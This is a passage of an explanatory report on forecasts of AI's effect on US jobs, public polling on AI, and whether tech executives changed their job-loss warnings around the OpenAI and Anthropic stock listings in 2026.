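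In July the job site Indeed asked 120 economists and labor market experts how AI would affect US employment over the next 12 months. Fifty-two percent expected at least a mild drag, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). They were divided about software development, Huang's favorite example, which ranked near the top of both the occupations they expected to lose most from AI and those they expected to gain most.

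The same panel expected unemployment to reach about 4.4 percent by December 2026 and stay there until mid-2027. By November the rate had already fallen to 4.0 percent, well below that forecast, but partly because people had left the labor force.

Economists' views have moved in the opposite direction from Altman's. In Indeed's survey, 61 percent said that over the past year they had raised their assessment of AI's potential to displace college-educated workers. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) had described the same shift in April. In July, more than 200 economists and others, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Nearly 2,000 people had signed it within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), lists "large-scale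 job displacement" among the risks but does not predict it. Many economists had at first nearly dismissed the threat, while Altman had been alarmed by it, so their views may have been converging.

### A forecast with probabilities

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces the disagreement to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs will appear and how quickly. Most polls mix the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates them by asking people how likely each level of AI progress is and then what would happen to the economy at that level. The institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

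On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can finish coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do almost all factory work.

Their typical forecast for the rapid scenario was unemployment of about 6 percent, far below the 10 to 20 percent Amodei had warned of. They expected the share of people working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline by 2050 to AI, equivalent to 10 million jobs. The rest would happen anyway as the population ages. Human Resources Director's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives a forecast of 59.2 percent for 2050 even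 with slow AI progress.

The economists therefore disagree with Amodei about how quickly employers will adopt AI as well as how capable it will become. Even if AI becomes extraordinarily capable, they expect employers to adopt it slowly. Several pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that chips, power plants and data centers take years to build. But they were far from certain. Their 80 percent range for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. At the low end, most American adults would neither work nor look for work.

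The 14 percent chance that economists gave rapid progress last winter may also be out of date. The survey closed before OpenAI's agents improved sharply at long research tasks during 2026, and the same economists might give a higher figure now.

### Fifteen million displaced workers

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates AI could displace about 15 million people, or 9 percent of the US workforce, over the next decade. This is the largest widely reported forecast from a bank. It is higher than the 10 million jobs in the rapid scenario, but the two figures cover different periods and outcomes. Dividing each total by the number of months makes the pace easier to compare. The table also includes the mildest version of Amodei's 2025 forecast, 10 percent unemployment after five years.

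| Forecast | Total | Period | Average per month | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs | 15 million | 10 years | 125,000 | They lose their jobs but may find others |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 10 million | 25 years | 33,000 | They are outside the labor force |
| Amodei, mildest version | 10 million | 5 years | 167,000 | They are unemployed |

American employers fill far more jobs than this every month. In October 2025 they made about 5.1 million hires, equal to 3.2 percent of payroll jobs (Lazzaro 2025). Briggs's 125,000 displaced workers would equal about one in 40 of those hires. If employers dismissed all of them and other layoffs did not fall, they would add about 7 percent to the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in an average month of 2026.

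The effect on unemployment depends on how long displaced people take to find work. If 125,000 people lose their jobs every month and each needs six months to find another, 750,000 are searching at any time. That adds about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If they need a year, it adds about 0.9 points. If they give up looking, participation falls instead, as in the rapid scenario. Briggs's figure of 15 million is compatible with Altman's rejection of a "jobs apocalypse", but millions of people would still have to change jobs, some for lower pay.

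The losses might also come unevenly. If half of the 15 million fell within two years, the pace would be about 310,000 a month, and if displaced workers took six months to find a job, the unemployment rate would rise by 1.1 percentage points. Competition for the remaining jobs would probably lengthen the search as well. The losses would also vary by occupation, so 5.1 million hires a month would do little to help a paralegal if most of them are in restaurants, warehouses and hospitals.

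Peter McCrory's July forecast, that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment, covers only one year. It is consistent with Briggs's estimate if displacement starts slowly, as Goldman's low figure for current losses suggests it has. McCrory made an exception for AI that automates innovation itself, which in standard economic models could bring much more abrupt change (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*).

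McCrory also pointed to Bureau of Labor Statistics projections of weaker growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support representatives. These projections can show which occupations are likely to do worse than others, but they cannot predict mass unemployment, because the bureau assumes the economy will be close to full employment in 2034.

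## Public hostility, stock listings and the change of message

Employers and economists disagreed about how many jobs AI would eliminate, but most Americans expected losses, and many disliked the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic were also about to ask investors for enormous sums. Journalists therefore suspected that Altman and others who softened their warnings that spring were protecting their companies. The dates support some of that suspicion, but it does not fit several of the executives.

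### What Americans told pollsters

The most relevant poll began about a week after Altman's talk in Sydney. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 percent of 4,531 adults worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37 percent did not worry about this at all. The 53 percent includes people who worried only about someone else in their household, so fewer may have feared for their own jobs. The worry was about equally common at all levels of education, but more common among Democrats (61 percent) than Republicans (47 percent).

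Americans had such fears well before AI executives began to reassure them. Our Today's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reported that in August 2025, 71 percent told the same pollsters they were concerned about AI putting "too many people out of work permanently". That question was about the whole country, so the lower figure in June 2026 does not mean the fear had faded. The share worried about the increased use of AI had risen from 68 percent in 2023 to 73 percent.

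NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March how they felt about AI. Twenty-six percent were positive, 27 percent neutral and 46 percent negative, which made AI about as unpopular as the Democratic Party. Only 5 percent were very positive, against 22 percent very negative. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57 percent in the same poll thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. But people who dislike AI may not base their vote on it. When NBC asked which issue mattered most to the country, AI was not among the nine options, and only 1 percent named an issue that wasn't listed.

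Young people were especially worried about AI's effect on jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reported that 60 percent of people under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 51 percent of all adults. People under 30 were also more likely than older adults to expect broad economic gains from AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young adults' concern was still rising in late June.

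The newest polls show no sign that reassurance worked. In February, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 percent in a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. The pollsters offered different answer choices, so the small differences between these figures mean little. About eight in ten adults in the September poll also wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority.

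凤凰网科技 describes a poll by Stanford and Berkeley researchers in which 77 percent of technology founders wanted the United States to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats. Executives who mostly talk to other founders could easily have misjudged how their warnings sounded to everyone else.

### Boos, marches and data centers

In May 2026, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he discussed AI's impact at their graduation. So many graduating classes did the same that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote a blog post in response. He told graduates they were better prepared for change than their elders and conceded that "people will insist on having a say" in how AI is used, Gizmodo reports.

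Campaigns against data centers threatened the companies more directly, because AI models cannot run without them. On 23 May, two days before Huang's interview, demonstrators protested at the Utah State Capitol against Stratos, a proposed data center of about 40,000 acres that might use 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Gizmodo says that such campaigns have been surprisingly successful, and infers that executives changed their message partly to overcome this resistance.

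Opponents of data centers often have worries other than job loss, which weakens that inference. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job loss. Support for a new data center nearby fell from 37 to 23 percent if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill. Telling people who worry most about electricity costs or blackouts that office jobs are safe would not address their main objection.

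Some protesters wanted to stop AI development altogether. In March, marchers called for a pause outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Someone also attacked Altman's home, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take* alludes to this in its opening request that readers put their Molotov cocktails away. Such an attack would give any executive a personal reason to want a calmer debate, though one attacker doesn't represent public opinion.

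### What the companies stood to gain

When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for an IPO within weeks. It might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion, Reuters reported in Carrier Management. Anthropic was also heading for a listing. Both companies needed the money because even massive revenue was not keeping pace with spending (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*).

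Their plans then diverged. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, on 18 November, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). It began trading the next day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) describes the offering as a record.

OpenAI confirmed its confidential filing on 8 June but has still not listed. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that by the end of June the company was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it now plans to list in the first half of 2027. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least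 $1.4 trillion. Because demand was weak, it lowered its target to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and it had received about $11 billion by early November. OpenAI could burn through $45 billion in 2026, so it has a reason to keep investors happy even without a listing date.

Nvidia's shares have traded for decades, so Huang had no offering to prepare. Public opposition that blocks data centers would still hurt Nvidia, and so would a loss of investor confidence in OpenAI, because Nvidia's sales depend partly on investors continuing to fund AI companies. But Nvidia also gains if employers believe AI can replace staff, since a company that expects to automate half of its call center has a good reason to pay for more computing. Huang's interests therefore do not clearly favor one message about jobs.

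The congressional elections of November 2026 gave the industry another reason to want a calmer public. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centers had become prominent in major races. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Either party could therefore have tried to win votes by turning against AI companies. Yet in September, leaders of those companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, which fits poorly with an effort to calm voters.

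### What OpenAI's Chris Lehane said

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave the clearest sign that the company worried about frightening people. In 2025 he told Punchbowl News that it was important to "really be straight up" about groups of workers whom AI might displace. In 2026 he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He said OpenAI's job was to explain why AI would be really good for people, their families and society. Gizmodo quotes both interviews and treats the second as revealing why the message changed.

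Lehane's two positions are compatible, since a company can be frank about who may lose a job and still be optimistic overall. But he clearly considered public fear a problem OpenAI had to deal with. His criticism of irresponsible talk would also apply to some of Altman's remarks in 2023.

OpenAI still expected disruption. Around the time of the Sydney talk, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation announced $250 million for work that includes helping workers through it. That funding would make little sense if OpenAI thought no one would need help, though it may also be good public relations.

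### New evidence or bad business

The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) asks whether executives wanted to win back the public or understood AI's role at work better. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, told the newspaper that either was possible. Executives may have noticed that the labor market was changing more slowly than they had expected, he said. They may also have realized that it was "simply bad business", as quoted by Tech Brew, to say that their great new product would destroy the economy.

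Both explanations could be true of Altman. He might have changed his mind gradually because the losses did not come, then said so in May because OpenAI was about to file. Even if he reassured people only to help OpenAI's share sale, he could still be right that entry-level jobs had held up better than he expected. His interest in the sale is a reason to check that claim against employment records and to look for what he left out.

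Altman's account, that events proved him wrong, has some support, because companies in other industries seem to have learned from experience. By December 2025, chief executives in those industries had become less likely to expect AI to reduce headcount, and most of them had no AI to sell. Tech Brew reports that AI was not performing as executives expected and that they could not easily tell which investments paid off. Ford was rehiring engineers to fix quality problems that automation could not solve, about a year after its chief executive, Jim Farley, made his sweeping forecast about white-collar jobs.

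New evidence is a weaker explanation for the timing. In March Altman was still warning of a "painful adjustment" over the next few years, and the employment records showed no abrupt change between then and late May. The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs was still growing. In Sydney Altman cited his email trial but no job figures.

The planned listing fits the timing better than public hostility alone, because OpenAI confirmed its filing 13 days after the talk. Fear of permanent job losses was already widespread in August 2025, only weeks after Altman's bleak remarks about customer support, so if polls were enough to change his message, he had reason to change it then. Hostility may have mattered more in 2026 because opponents were obstructing data centers and an election was near.

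If upcoming share sales caused the general change of tone, executives at companies that were already listed should have changed less. The table compares six of them.

| Executive | Listing ahead in May 2026? | Earlier message | Later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Whole classes of jobs will go | May 2026: no "jobs apocalypse" |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026: more hopeful; June 2026: lasting job loss possible |
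| Jassy, Amazon | No | June 2025: AI will shrink the corporate workforce | February 2026: AI could create jobs |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No | January 2025: less need for programmers eventually | Mid-2026: in theory, more jobs if AI raises productivity faster than it automates |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | No | February 2026: AI will automate most professional tasks | June 2026: tasks are not jobs |
| Huang, Nvidia | No | July 2025: no mass losses unless ideas run out | May 2026: more jobs "very likely" |

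Jassy, Zuckerberg and Suleyman all became more reassuring though their companies had no share sale ahead, so listings cannot fully explain the change. Their companies share other interests with OpenAI. All three sell or build AI, need data centers and have been laying people off. Jassy spoke of new jobs before NBC's poll and the spring's graduation ceremonies, so those events are a poor explanation for his remarks.

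Altman's behavior after May casts some doubt on the idea that he wanted only to reassure investors. On 11 September he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI's makers of moving quickly and irresponsibly. An executive who wanted above all to avoid alarm would probably not have given safety as his reason. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the safety fears valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Safety was also a more flattering reason for delay than a valuation OpenAI could not yet get, and the reports from June and December suggest that the valuation mattered too.

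### Whether the warnings were marketing

A more cynical explanation is that both the warnings and the reassurance were sales talk. The Next Web argues that the warnings made the technology seem powerful, and that the new optimism makes the stock listings look better. Gizmodo suggests that talk of mass job losses could attract investors who wanted a share in technology that cuts labor costs. It could also support AI companies' claim that they alone understood the technology and should control it.

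A forecast that AI will eliminate half of junior office jobs is also an estimate of what AI products are worth to employers. A bank that pays 100 junior analysts $80,000 each, for example, spends $8 million a year on them, and might pay up to $4 million a year for AI that could do half of their work. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership and decision-making at the Wharton business school, told The Wall Street Journal that there had been too much early hype.

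But some of the warnings were poor advertising. In 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell, Altman was already talking about destroying jobs. Amodei proposed his token tax alongside his 2025 forecast, and Anthropic would have had to pay it too. The proposal carried little risk for him as long as no government was about to adopt it, but someone trying to sell a product has no obvious reason to suggest taxing it.

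A larger problem is that the marketing explanation fits almost anything an executive might say. If a warning advertises the product and a reassurance advertises the shares, neither can be evidence against the explanation. A better test would be to compare what executives tell different audiences, since an executive who is selling should stress labor savings to employers and job security to the public. Altman gave his warning about customer support to bankers in July 2025 and his reassurance at a bank's conference in May 2026, so the audiences were too similar to explain the change.

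### Amodei's duty to warn, and Huang's consistency

Amodei said he wanted to help governments and companies prepare, which explains why he would renew his warning in June even though a listing was ahead and the press was praising his softer tone. The renewed warning is also the strongest evidence against the idea that executives have to be cheerful before a share sale. The Next Web wrote that "you do not sell a jobs apocalypse to retail investors", but five months after the June essay, Anthropic sold its shares for more than the expected price. The sale does not show that the warnings helped, because investors may have looked at the company's revenue and ignored Amodei's views on employment.

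However, Amodei's June statement does not entirely fit a duty to warn. A government planning for unemployment needs to know roughly how many people might lose their jobs and by when, and he had dropped both the figure and the deadline he gave in 2025. He may have become less certain, but a company about to list also has reason to avoid precise forecasts that could embarrass it later.

In Sydney, Altman defended his own warnings on similar grounds. He may have spoken up out of a sense of duty and later revised his forecast because the job losses had not appeared. The dates are consistent with that reading, which is the most charitable one, but also with his having found the revised opinion useful to OpenAI and chosen a good moment to share it.

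Huang's position needs a different explanation because his view did not change. CTV News notes that he was already saying in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has also long predicted that AI would create jobs. When asked in May why people feared for their jobs, Bezos said that smart people kept telling them to. He now runs Prometheus, an AI company worth $41 billion, so he also has a commercial interest in AI.

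Consistency does not make Huang or Bezos impartial, because an interest that lasts for years can shape an opinion from the start. But Huang believed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates before the hostility of spring 2026, so that hostility did not cause his belief. At most, the hostility may explain why he expressed the belief more harshly in May.
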